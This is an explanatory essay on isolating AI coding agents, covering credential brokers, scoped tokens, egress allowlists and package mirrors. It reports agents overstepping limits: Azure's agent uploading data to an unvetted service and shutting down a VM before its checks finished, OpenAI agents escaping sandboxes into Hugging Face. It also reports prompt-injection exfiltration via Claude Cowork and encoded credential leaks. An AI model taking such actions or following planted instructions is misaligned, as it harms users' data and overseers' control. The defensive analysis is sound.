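Engineers made this separation long before AI agents existed. SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer, can identify a user by a private key. The user's computer signs a message with the key, and the server checks the signature. A program called ssh-agent keeps the private key and signs on behalf of other programs. According to its OpenBSD manual, *ssh-agent.1*, it never sends them the key, only the signature. A hardware key stores the private key and signs on a separate device, so even someone who takes over the computer cannot copy the key.

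But ssh-agent offers little protection if nothing limits how others use it. A user can forward it to a remote server, which lets programs there request signatures too. bernat.ch's *Safer SSH agent forwarding* quotes the official warning that an attacker on that server cannot obtain the key but can use it to log in elsewhere as the user. OpenSSH's *SSH agent restriction* explains that ssh-agent originally could not distinguish a forwarded request from a local one. Users could make a key expire or require confirmation for each use, but few did, and attackers could fairly easily trick people into confirming. OpenSSH's developers later added a way to limit which servers a key can be used to reach.

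### Why a secret inside the sandbox is exposed

Developers often supply secrets through environment variables or files. An environment variable is a named setting that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it launches. A token meant for Git can therefore also reach the test suite and the installation script of any package the agent adds. On Linux, a program can read its own environment as a file. Microsoft mentions a publicly reported case in which someone got a coding agent to read that file and find a working API key, a credential for a service's programming interface.

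Credentials are no safer in ordinary files. *Caging the Agents* reports that an audit of nine agents at a healthcare company found 12 API keys, including a GitHub token, in one agent's shell start-up file. Every account on the machine could also read a configuration file that held all of an agent's stored credentials. The company restricted that file to its owner the same day. That stops other accounts from reading the file, but code that the agent runs under its own account still can.

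Once a secret reaches the model's prompt, copies can accumulate in conversation histories, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026). A network allowlist does not solve the problem, because a thief can often send a stolen token to a site the agent needs, such as GitHub, or use it there.

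### One push through Microsoft's proxy

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent runs unmodified versions of Git and other command-line tools in its microVM. They ask for credentials in their usual way but receive an opaque handle, a stand-in that is worthless anywhere except at Microsoft's proxy. In the billing repair, a push would work like this:

1. The agent calls the tool that pushes the branch. Git asks for a credential and receives a handle created for this call.
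2. Git sends its request with the handle, and the request reaches the proxy, which runs outside the microVM.
3. The proxy checks that the tool call is still active. A handle that a program saved from an earlier call fails here.
4. It checks the destination. A handle for the billing repository does not work for another repository or for a public page on the same site.
5. It checks the operation. Permission to push one branch does not include permission to administer the repository.
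6. It checks that nothing has used the handle before.
7. If every check passes, the proxy adds a short-lived GitHub credential to the outgoing request. The handle stops working once the request is complete.

The real credential never enters the microVM's files, memory or environment, or the model's prompt. But the proxy has to read a request to change the credential in it. Connections to services such as GitHub are encrypted, so this kind of proxy generally has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again. This means it also has access to the source code and any other data passing through.

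A thief who copies the handle out of the microVM cannot use it at GitHub. But a hostile program inside the microVM could in principle make one push of its own to the same branch if it sent the handle through the proxy before Git did.

A misled agent can still push flawed code by calling the tool normally. The single-use rule does not prevent repeated pushes, because each call gets a new handle. Limiting the number of pushes takes a separate rule or a person who approves each one, and Microsoft currently requires such approval for all changes.

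### Sidecars, placeholders and session tokens

*Caging the Agents* describes a design that keeps the keys in a sidecar, a helper container that runs beside the agent's container. The agent sends the sidecar a request without a key, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request to the outside service. The sidecar can also limit how often the agent sends requests, where they go and how large they are. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the sidecar but cannot read the keys.

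Microsoft's handles are more restrictive than the sidecar because each one covers a single operation during a single call. The sidecar, as described, accepts any request that its general rules allow for as long as the agent runs, but it is simpler to operate because nobody has to work out in advance what each tool call may do.

The paper says the sidecar eliminates this kind of credential exposure, but its figures do not test that claim because they cover 90 days when the agents kept their credentials in files. It lists the sidecar as part of the system the company was still moving to. Four less serious findings about credential files were still open after the audit.

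*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) places the broker on a different machine. The agent writes a named placeholder in place of the secret, and a gateway substitutes the real secret only after authorising the call. Kodathala also tested two agent programs that kept their built-in shell, file and web tools alongside the gateway. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. If the gateway has the only copy of the secret, a request that bypasses it reaches the service without a credential.

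In the local version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for secrets. The virtual machine receives a separate token that has less authority and lasts for one session. Code in the virtual machine holds this token and could copy it, but a leaked token can be revoked without revoking the user's own credentials.

### What CapSeal promises and what its tests measured

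*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that carries out the whole action for the agent. The agent asks for a capability, which is permission to perform one kind of action during one session. If the broker's policy allows it, the agent receives a handle and can submit the details of each request.

For a web request, the capability fixes the method, the host, the path and, if required, the structure of the content. For example, an agent that needs a language model might be able to send correctly structured chat requests to one address and nothing else. The broker rejects any login header the agent supplies and adds the real key itself. It also removes credentials from the response, because some services repeat parts of a request in their replies.

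For SSH, the broker runs the remote command itself. Jin and colleagues rejected ssh-agent forwarding because it would give the AI agent a general-purpose channel whose misuse is hard to limit. Their capability instead specifies the server, the user, how the command must begin, how many arguments it may have and how much output it may return. The broker also compares the server's key with a previously recorded key, so that an attacker cannot substitute another machine under the same name. Teams that rely on forwarding would have to change how they work.

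CapSeal's design has four goals, and the tests cover only two. Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that give the agent its secrets directly, using scripted prompts designed to obtain or misuse a key.

| Goal | Test | Direct access | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtains the secret | Prompts asking for an API key | Leaked in 100% of trials | 0% |
| The agent never obtains the secret | Prompts asking for an SSH secret | 0% | 0% |
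| The agent can perform only approved actions | Requests to a forbidden address or for a forbidden command | 0% succeeded | 0% succeeded |
| Nobody can reuse a captured request | Not measured | – | – |
| Nobody can alter the record of actions unnoticed | Not measured | – | – |

CapSeal made a difference only in the first row. The third row doesn't show whether the broker's restrictions work, because misuse also never succeeded in the unprotected systems. The restrictions may well work, but a useful test would have to include attacks that succeed without them.

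The speed results are clearer. CapSeal raised the median time for a local web request from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds, and for an SSH command from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds. Both increases are negligible compared with the time a model call takes. All harmless test requests succeeded with and without the broker.

### An experiment on a credential vault

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI. The vault stores each credential in a connector, a record that also names the web host where the credential may be sent. The agent's code can read the connector's identifier but not the credential. When the code sends a request to that host, the vault adds the credential to the outgoing request.

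Two experiments were run on September 27, 2026, from inside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. One used a connector for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other used a connector for GitHub. The expected result of every probe was written down beforehand.

| What they tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Searching the environment variables | None of the 20 variables had a suspicious name or a value that looked like a credential |
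| Reading the file that lists a program's environment | The file was readable but contained no recognisable secret |
| Checking 12 usual locations for credential files, and folders where systems place secrets | Nothing was there |
| Inspecting a GitHub request before it left the program | It had no login header |
| Asking GitHub to identify the user | GitHub accepted the request as authenticated |
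| Sending requests to three services that repeat back what they receive | No credential appeared in the replies |
| Asking OpenAI for its list of models, in both experiments | OpenAI refused because the request had no credential |
| Contacting the internal addresses where Google and Amazon machines can obtain their own cloud credentials | Both attempts timed out after six seconds |
| Requesting data from FRED | FRED refused because the request lacked a key |

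All 16 security probes gave the expected result. Five tested whether the vault added the credential only for the right host. Another ten, two per topic, covered the environment, the file system, disclosure to other sites, cloud credentials, and whether the calling program could see the credential. The last tested whether an authorised call worked.

The successful GitHub request shows that the vault did add credentials. If it had added none, none could have leaked, and the other probes would have looked just as good.

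The FRED experiment lacks that confirmation. The connector was configured to send the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the web address, so the request failed. Kenney and colleagues scored working connections separately from security, so this failure does not reduce the 16 out of 16. The failure did not expose the key, but it shows that a vault can protect a credential and still leave the agent unable to use it. It also weakens the experiment's clean results as evidence, because nothing showed that the vault was adding the FRED key to any request.

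The search for leaked secrets relied on common formats, so it could have missed a secret in an unusual format. The experiments did not cover redirects from one site to another, token renewal, or an attacker who controls the approved service. Kenney and colleagues also did not verify how the vault encrypts its contents, isolates customers from one another, or records who used a credential. They describe the work as a small functional check and recommend running an established set of prompt injection attacks against the vault next.

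### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

A broker is safer if the credentials it adds are narrow and short-lived. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines token exchange, a standard way to obtain such credentials. Token exchange extends OAuth, the common system for letting one program access a service on a user's behalf.

The broker sends an existing token to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and specifies where the new token will be used and for what. The server applies its own policy and returns a token that may be much narrower than the original. In the standard's example, the new token is for one internal service and expires after a minute. A request should name as few services as possible, because a request for two permissions at three services asks for both permissions at all three.

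The new token can represent the user in two ways. With impersonation, it identifies only the user to the receiving service, so the service's records would show that the developer pushed the billing repair. With delegation, it identifies both the developer and the agent. It can also list earlier participants if one agent passed the job to another, although a service may use only the current one when deciding whether to allow a request.

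Services do not yet represent these relationships consistently. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications define no common way to represent them across the kinds of tokens that agents use.

Token exchange has two weaknesses that a broker must account for. Revoking the original token does not necessarily revoke the new one, so a short lifetime is often the only dependable limit on the new token's use. And if the authorization server does not check who is requesting the exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

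Silverlock uses token exchange in Cloudflare's design for agents. When a task starts, a broker exchanges the agent service's broad identity for a token that names the agent, the person it acts for and the task. The token expires no later than the end of the task.

### Tying a token to a key

The token in the standard's example is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it for that minute. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, addresses this with DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in which the client (the program using the token) proves that it holds a private key it does not share.

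When the client requests a token, it signs a short proof with its private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key. The client then signs a new proof for each request. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service rejects the request if the signature is wrong or these details do not match. Someone who finds only the token in a log cannot produce a valid proof.

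The proof doesn't cover the query (the part of a web address after the question mark), the content of the request, or its other headers. For a payment, the amount and recipient are usually in the content, so the same proof would be valid for a different amount or recipient. Encryption normally prevents outsiders from changing a request on its way to the service, but it can't stop a program from changing the request before it is encrypted. Silverlock therefore has the harness finalize the complete request before checking it, then send exactly the version it approved.

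DPoP also assumes that no hostile code runs alongside the key. Fett and colleagues explain that such code can request new proofs while the client is online, even if hardware prevents the key from being copied. It can also create proofs with future dates and copy them elsewhere for later use, unless the service requires each proof to include an unpredictable value it recently issued.

An agent's sandbox may well contain hostile code, so storing a key there would add little protection. In Cloudflare's design, the harness keeps the key and the model never receives it, so a stolen token is useless without the harness.

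### Secrets that arrive as data

A broker can withhold only the secrets it manages. In one investigation, Microsoft's Azure agent found a credential that someone had saved in a customer's repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and stored it in its memory with a note never to use it.

The agent meant well, but the note could not undo the exposure because the secret had already spread to the memory store, the investigation notes and other agents working on the task. Engineers usually have a list of places to check when they replace a leaked credential, but the list included none of these.

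Agents that read code are likely to come across more such secrets. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which counted about 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) during 2024. Some may have expired or never worked, so the number of usable ones is unknown. Logs, configuration files and database records can also contain secrets, and some legitimate commands are designed to retrieve them.

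Microsoft is internally testing a second filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model sees it. The filter can remove only the secrets it recognises, and it does not necessarily keep them out of the sandbox, where a program could read them directly from a file in the repository. Removing the credential from the repository and replacing it would protect against both the agent and any other reader.

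### Attacks on the broker

Putting many credentials in one place makes that place worth attacking. Kenney and colleagues give the example of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024, the company disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications and advised affected customers to replace them. The disclosure does not establish that the intruder took or used every secret.

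Jin and colleagues call the broker in their system, CapSeal, a "high-value target". It runs on the same computer as the agent and relies on the operating system to keep the two apart. Its guarantees do not hold against someone with administrator rights on that computer, who could read the broker's memory or replace the program. This is a serious limitation if the agent's code shares a kernel with the broker.

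A separate machine removes this route, but the broker can still have flaws. Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's machine defeats the design. Jin and colleagues suggest, as an extension, a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of the processor that isolates its contents from the rest of the machine. Their prototype does not include one.

Companies can also limit what an attacker gets by breaking into the broker. A broker that obtains a one-minute token for each request holds fewer lasting secrets than one that stores permanent keys, although it still needs a credential of its own to obtain the tokens. Giving each team its own broker would prevent one break-in from exposing every team's credentials, but the company would have more systems to maintain.

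### Credentials with too much authority

Kenney and colleagues estimated how much their vault reduces eight threats. They rated the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. These are their own judgements about their own product, but the differences between the threats are informative. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for finding one in the sandbox fell from 20 to 4. The score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, because an attacker can still influence what the agent asks for.

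A connector with too many permissions barely improved, falling from 20 to 15. If a token can delete records, an agent that uses it through the vault can delete them too, unless something else prevents it. A broker can check each request, as Microsoft's does, but tests of the vault did not show that it restricts anything except a request's destination.

Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and human approval for actions such as deleting data or transferring money. The service that issues a credential can also enforce its own limits. If GitHub restricts the token for the billing repair to one repository, a mistake in the proxy's rules cannot give the agent access to the company's other repositories.

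## Limiting where an isolated agent can send data

A token that works for only one repository protects the company's other repositories, but it does not keep the billing program's source code private. The agent has to read that code, and every program the agent runs can read it too. If the sandbox has an open internet connection, any of those programs can send the code to a stranger's server without stealing a credential or breaking out of the sandbox. Engineers therefore also restrict egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox.

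### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this danger using the example of a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but the program needs its input and might secretly pass that data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except the customer. Lampson noted that a leak usually leaves no evidence, whereas a wrong calculation leaves evidence in the program's output.

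Some leaks use storage that the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Others use what Lampson called legitimate channels, the outputs that the outsider is supposed to receive. His example is the bill for using the program, because the amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data. A third kind of leak uses a covert channel, a side effect that nobody intended to carry information. A program can send data this way by varying how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the slowdown.

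Forbidding the program to call any other program, including the operating system, would stop all of these leaks, but Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical". He proposed two weaker rules. Under the transitivity rule, if the confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine the called program too. Under the masking rule, the customer determines what the program puts into each legitimate or covert channel. For example, if the customer works out the bill in advance, the program cannot choose the amount and so cannot hide data in it. The fixed report format in Silverlock's accounting example uses the same principle.

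According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that engineers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much data a covert channel can carry. At one bit per second, a program would need about four minutes to leak a 256-bit key but 25 years to leak a 100-megabyte repository.

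Any code an agent runs is untrusted and could send data to an attacker, or just to a website the agent found useful. It could send the whole repository over an open internet connection in seconds, so engineers restrict that connection first.

### Refusing connections by default

A default-deny rule blocks all outgoing connections except to destinations on an allowlist. NVIDIA recommends this for agents, with an allowlist limited to what the task needs and with controls that the agent cannot reach. Because of such rules, its security testers could not open a direct connection to the agent's machine and had to do everything by persuading the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They also had to restart sessions when the agent began refusing.

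Microsoft learned from its Azure SRE Agent that a written instruction is a poor substitute for network restrictions. In one test, an alert included a screenshot, and the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the image and read the text that came back. The agent's prompt included an instruction not to send data out, but the network allowed the upload. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the image contained only test data. With a real alert, the same steps could have put a customer's data on the server of a company Microsoft had never vetted.

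Microsoft now blocks outgoing connections by default at a boundary outside the agent's microVM. The agent can still try to upload a screenshot, but the connection fails. A team that needs the agent to read screenshots must give it an approved tool.

A network rule also works when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In Anthropic's exercise, the employee gave Claude an attacker's prompt, which made it send out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. The prompt had Claude encode the credentials before sending them, so a filter that searches outgoing data for recognisable keys might have missed them. A default-deny rule would block the transfer without having to recognise the data, because the attacker's address is not on the list of allowed destinations.

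After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so the staff added a distinctive string to the discussion to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What a firewall can check

The control should sit outside the sandbox, where the agent's code cannot switch it off. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes how Vercel does this with a firewall on the host. When code in the sandbox tries to contact a website, the process is roughly as follows:

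1. The code looks up the site's name to get its numerical address. The host redirects the lookup to the firewall, which filters it by the sandbox's list of allowed names.
2. The code opens a connection. The host redirects this too, whether or not the code cooperates.
3. The code begins an encrypted session, normally by stating the site's name in readable form. The firewall checks the name against the allowlist and the numerical address against the permitted and forbidden ranges.
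4. If both checks pass, the firewall connects to the site and relays the encrypted traffic without reading it.

In this mode, the firewall can identify that the sandbox is contacting GitHub but not which repository it is reading or writing. For chosen sites, the firewall can instead decrypt and inspect each request, using a certificate authority it creates for that one sandbox. It can then allow only one path on the site, or allow reading but not writing. Decrypting requests also lets the firewall add credentials that the sandbox never receives. Cloudflare (2026) describes a similar proxy for its own sandboxes, which refuses any host not on the allowed list once a developer has set one.

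Tuttle also lists ways data has left sandboxes whose isolation was otherwise working. In one, name lookups remained available in a sandbox that was supposed to be offline. In another, the software treated an empty allowlist as permission to connect anywhere. In a third, the policy check and the proxy interpreted the same hostname differently. The first two are simple to fix by applying the allowlist to lookups as well and blocking all connections when the list is empty. For the third, the program that checks the hostname should also make the connection, using the name exactly as it checked it.

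### Network access during set-up only

A coding task often needs the internet mainly at the start, to install packages. So OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs set-up scripts first, with network access and any secrets they need, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The system then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access unless the user has enabled it for that environment. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says the service can save the prepared container for up to 12 hours, so later tasks begin with the packages already installed. All internet traffic passes through a proxy.

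The set-up phase is still a risk because its scripts have full internet access and run after the service has copied the repository into the container. A malicious package could send out the source code and set-up secrets during installation, before the agent does anything. Keeping the agent offline protects against a misled agent, but users still need to control which packages the scripts install.

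OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of what can happen if a user turns on internet access for an agent. The user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue, and the issue contains a request to run a script that sends the latest commit message to an outside server. A developer who turns on access can permit every site or use an allowlist that starts either empty or with OpenAI's preset. OpenAI warns that finding the right sites may take some trial and error.

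On a developer's own computer, Codex also starts with network access off for the commands it runs. One setting turns the network on, and a second, which is off by default, limits which destinations the commands can reach. If a developer turns on only the first, the commands have unrestricted network access. With both on, Codex allows no outside destination until the developer adds one, and a rule that blocks a site overrides any rule that allows it.

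These local rules also block private addresses, such as those on the company's own network, even if an allowed name leads to one. Codex looks up the name before it allows the connection, but the name could lead to a different address moments later. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Codex could eliminate it by forcing the connection to use the address it checked, as Sandlock's supervisor does.

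Web search is a separate route, because the search tool does not need the network access that commands use. By default, Codex takes results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes the agent less likely to encounter newly planted text, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. If a user gives Codex full access to the machine, web search switches to live results by default.

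*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a less strict policy than pure default-deny for the agents OpenAI's own staff use. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and asks for approval when Codex tries to reach an unfamiliar site. A second model can grant some of these approvals. Work stops less often than under default-deny, but a person or model then decides whether data can reach an unfamiliar site, and both make mistakes.

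GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that repository owners can add sites to the Copilot agent's allowlist, drop GitHub's recommended list or turn the firewall off. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the proposed code change. The warning helps a developer find a site missing from the allowlist, and it can alert a reviewer that the agent tried to contact a site it had no reason to use. A leak through an allowed site produces no warning, and Anthropic points out that the log would show only a successful, authorised request.

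### What an allowed destination permits

An allowlist specifies which sites an agent can reach, but security depends on what the agent can do there. A site that lets programmers download code may also let them publish it. Allowing the site gives the agent both abilities unless another control distinguishes downloading from publishing.

A convenient preset list can allow many more sites than a task needs. OpenAI's list of "common dependencies" has 71 entries, including GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket, Google, Microsoft's Azure cloud and the main package registries. The billing repair might need two of them. Many of the others let anyone, including an attacker, open an account and upload data to it. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* reports that security researchers have demonstrated ways to send data out through the sites on this list, and that these methods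 still work.

Anthropic learned of the problem in Claude Cowork from an outside report. Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's own API, the interface programs use to access its services, because Cowork cannot function without it. In the reported attack, the user's shared folder contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the allowlist, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

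The virtual machine had worked as designed. But the allowlist entry that let Cowork send messages to the model also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had treated the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and it concluded that each entry is better understood as a "capability grant" covering every function available at that address.

Removing the address would have disabled the product, so Anthropic restricted what Cowork could do there. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to the API and passes only those that carry the token issued to that session, so requests with an attacker's key are rejected. If a misled agent uploaded a file with the session's own token, the file would stay in the user's account, where the attacker could not open it. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another site.

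Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. The proxy has to run where it can identify requests from the virtual machine. But if the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that took over the machine's kernel might be able to interfere with it. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where it can also identify which sandbox sent a request but is harder for the sandbox's code to reach.

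Anthropic also concludes from the leak that companies should test their own network rules at least as thoroughly as the isolation software they adopt from others. The widely used components in its products, such as gVisor and the virtual machine software, had proved dependable, and the part that failed was a proxy Anthropic had written itself.

Some restrictions limit how an agent can use a site without accounting for everything the site offers. Codex users can limit an agent's web requests to the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally read information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still put data in the address of a page it requests, and the server can record that address. The limit is therefore useful where outsiders cannot see the server's records, but it does little at a site the attacker controls.

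An approved server may also pass data to another server. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported such a flaw in Vercel's sandbox. The sandbox contacted only an approved server, but code inside could make that server send data to an outside one. AIR, the security company that found the flaw, said in October that Vercel still needed time to work out a fix, and that it had seen no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. A company can restrict outgoing connections from the approved servers it runs. It can also approve fewer servers run by others, and keep sensitive data out of sandboxes that can reach them.

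### Package mirrors

Installing everything in advance does not suit every task. In nearly a third of the agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent used new packages after its first step. An agent that must add packages as it works needs continued access to a source of packages.

Many companies use a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of packages from the public registries. The sandbox gets packages from the mirror, which contacts the internet, so engineers can block the sandbox's direct access to the registries. They can also have the mirror scan packages or refuse unapproved ones.

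The connection to the mirror is a residual grant because the task needs it. Lampson's transitivity rule addresses this situation, in which confined code can call a program that is not confined. Engineers cannot easily confine the mirror, because it has to fetch things from the internet, and they cannot simply trust it, because it is a complex program that takes requests from code that may be hostile. If sandboxes can also write to the mirror, one sandbox can leave data there for another, which makes the mirror a storage channel.

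OpenAI used package mirrors in its research environment so that containers could install software without contacting public registries directly. In July 2026, agents in one of its security evaluations reached the internet through a flaw in such a service, then broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that denying a sandbox direct internet access is not enough if the sandbox can reach and exploit a shared service that has internet access.

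The new design assumes that an attacker or an agent may take over any one sandbox, service or machine. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. This makes it harder for the code to take over the host and use the host's network connections.

Two separate layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the cluster, the group of machines that runs the work. Both limit connections to OpenAI's internal systems as well as to the outside world. If code disables the first layer, the second should still block forbidden connections. This works only if the layers are independent, because a flaw in software they share could defeat both. OpenAI is therefore adding controls to stop a sandbox or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

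If a task needs packages, both layers have to let the sandbox reach whatever supplies them, so a second layer alone does not solve the problem of the mirror. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can still reach, so that none of them is easier to escape through than the sandbox itself. It has stopped giving new research workloads a shared credential for the mirror and has limited the types of request they can make to it.

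OpenAI no longer allows high-risk workloads to reach the internet, directly or through another service. They can get web content only from a service that supplies stored copies. Other research work may fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the case. Separate monitoring checks for attempts to get around these rules and for unusually large transfers, which could indicate data leaking through a permitted connection.

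OpenAI said much of this work was still in progress. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reported in October that the company had resumed training its most advanced models without live internet access, after agents had bypassed sandbox controls and found weaknesses in its isolation.

A company that runs a coding agent can apply the same approach to its own mirror on a smaller scale. The mirror can offer only approved versions of packages, accept only download requests, and store nothing that a sandbox sends. A separate process can fetch new packages from the internet, so the server that the sandbox connects to needs no internet access. The agent has to wait when it needs an unapproved package.

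### The destinations in the billing repair

To write an allowlist for the billing repair, the developer can list everything the job might contact and ask what else each connection would permit. That list would include a payment company's test service if the program's tests also send requests to it.

| Destination | What an unrestricted connection permits | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Sending files to any account with that provider | Run the harness outside the sandbox, so that the agent's code needs no connection to the model |
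| Package registry | Downloading hostile packages or publishing private code as a package | Install fixed versions during set-up, then close the connection or switch to a download-only mirror |
| GitHub | Writing to any repository for which the code has a token, including an attacker's | Have a proxy allow one repository and branch, and replace any login the code supplies |
| Name lookup service | Sending data inside the names it asks about | Answer only for names on the allowlist |
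| Payment company's test service | Putting private data in the description of a test payment | Run a substitute inside the sandbox that returns prepared answers |
| Company network | Reaching internal databases and services that issue credentials | Refuse all private addresses |
| Documentation websites | Reading hostile text and sending data in page requests | Search a stored index through the harness |

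Several of these connections can be removed. The code never needs the company network, and it can use the substitute payment service inside the sandbox. But writing the substitute takes work, and tests that pass against its prepared answers may still fail against the real service. A developer who needs to check the code against the real service could run those few tests separately, after reviewing the code.

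Limiting when the sandbox is online reduces the remaining exposure. Tuttle notes that a firewall's rules can change while the sandbox is running, so the sandbox can go offline after set-up and reconnect to GitHub only for the final push.

Even that connection is optional. When Codex finishes a cloud task, it presents its answer and a list of its changes, and the user decides whether to propose them on GitHub. The agent can therefore complete the whole billing repair without network access of its own, if the developer's packages and tests allow it. This is less convenient for the company, because the agent cannot look up current documentation or add a package that the set-up script left out.

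The agent must still return its work through what Lampson calls a legitimate channel. In the billing repair, this channel reveals little because the changes go to a private repository and the reply goes to a developer who can already read the code. If the repository were public, any private data the agent copied into its changes could become visible to everyone once someone published those changes.

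An agent that serves many people can also leak data in its replies. NVIDIA's testers could not send credentials out of some agents' sandboxes over the network, so they persuaded the agents to reveal the credentials in the chat. The sandbox's allowlist does not prevent this, because the harness delivers the reply. NVIDIA recommends letting only authorised users talk to each agent and giving the agent no more access than the person it is answering has.

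## Harm done with permitted actions

An agent can do harm with the access its task requires if it uses that access at the wrong time, on the wrong target or for the wrong person. It doesn't need to escape its sandbox, copy a credential or contact an unapproved server. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, an article from the access-control company Permit.io, distinguishes host isolation, which restricts how far code can spread on a machine, from authority isolation, which restricts what an agent can do through services that accept its requests. A company can isolate the machine perfectly and still give the agent a token that lets it replace the live version of the company's product.

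### A valid command at the wrong time

When the logging service failed, Microsoft's Azure agent deallocated a virtual machine with only three of its five safety checks complete. The agent stole no token, leaked no data and bypassed no network rule. If the last two checks had passed, the same command would have been correct, so a filter that examines only commands could not have caught the mistake.

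The system around the model had two weaknesses. The five checks were only an instruction, and nothing forced the agent to stop when one became unavailable. The system also had an approval policy, but it did not cover the path the agent's command took.

A conventional program could fix the first weakness. Because Microsoft knew the five checks in advance, the program that carries out deallocations could require a recent result from each one before proceeding. A failure of the logging service would then delay the shutdown. This works only for conditions that somebody can write down beforehand, but it does not depend on the agent noticing that it is uncertain.

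Addressing the second weakness requires what Jarmak calls an effective gate, which can stop an action. An advisory review is not enough, because it can record a rejection without preventing the action.

### Two routine steps that leak a key

Sometimes each action is harmless and only the sequence does damage. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and then to publish the whole repository on GitHub. The configuration file contains a private API key, so publishing the repository leaks the key. Adam and colleagues observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

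A credential broker would not have prevented the leak, because the key was ordinary text in a file. A network allowlist would not have prevented it either, because the task requires access to GitHub. A rule against combining file copying with publishing, like the forbidden combinations in Noyan's design, would also block much normal work. Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed policy can prevent such leaks only through blanket restrictions, such as cutting off the network, and that users would soon disable these restrictions.

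One proposal is to set the policy separately for each tool call. An analysis program reads a tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or using the network. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that receives new rules with every call. Before the call, a program on the user's side compares the listed effects with the policy and allows, restricts or refuses the call. A prototype correctly checked how one real tool server used its sandboxes and found effects that had no sandbox. But the design only enforces an existing policy, so a person or another program must still work out, for example, that a particular file should stay private.

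Two simpler measures would help prevent this leak. A scanner can search for recognisable keys before each push, and the company can let the agent create only private repositories, so that a person has to make them public. If a key gets out, the company has to revoke it, because deleting the repository does not remove copies other people have made.

A tool can also do more than its description covers. Adam and colleagues describe a tool that writes a file as advertised but also reports the length of the text to a metrics service. A user who approves the write cannot know about the report. Microsoft found that a tool server could silently expand what it did after the company started using it, and that the protocol could not detect the change. Microsoft has since closed that gap in its own system. Anthropic advises treating remote tools outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and trying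 them on fake data first.

### The confused deputy

This kind of harm is older than language models. Hardy (1988) named one form of it in *The Confused Deputy*, based on an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a folder called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that folder.

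Tymshare kept its billing records in a file in the same folder. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The user had no right to change the billing records, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite them.

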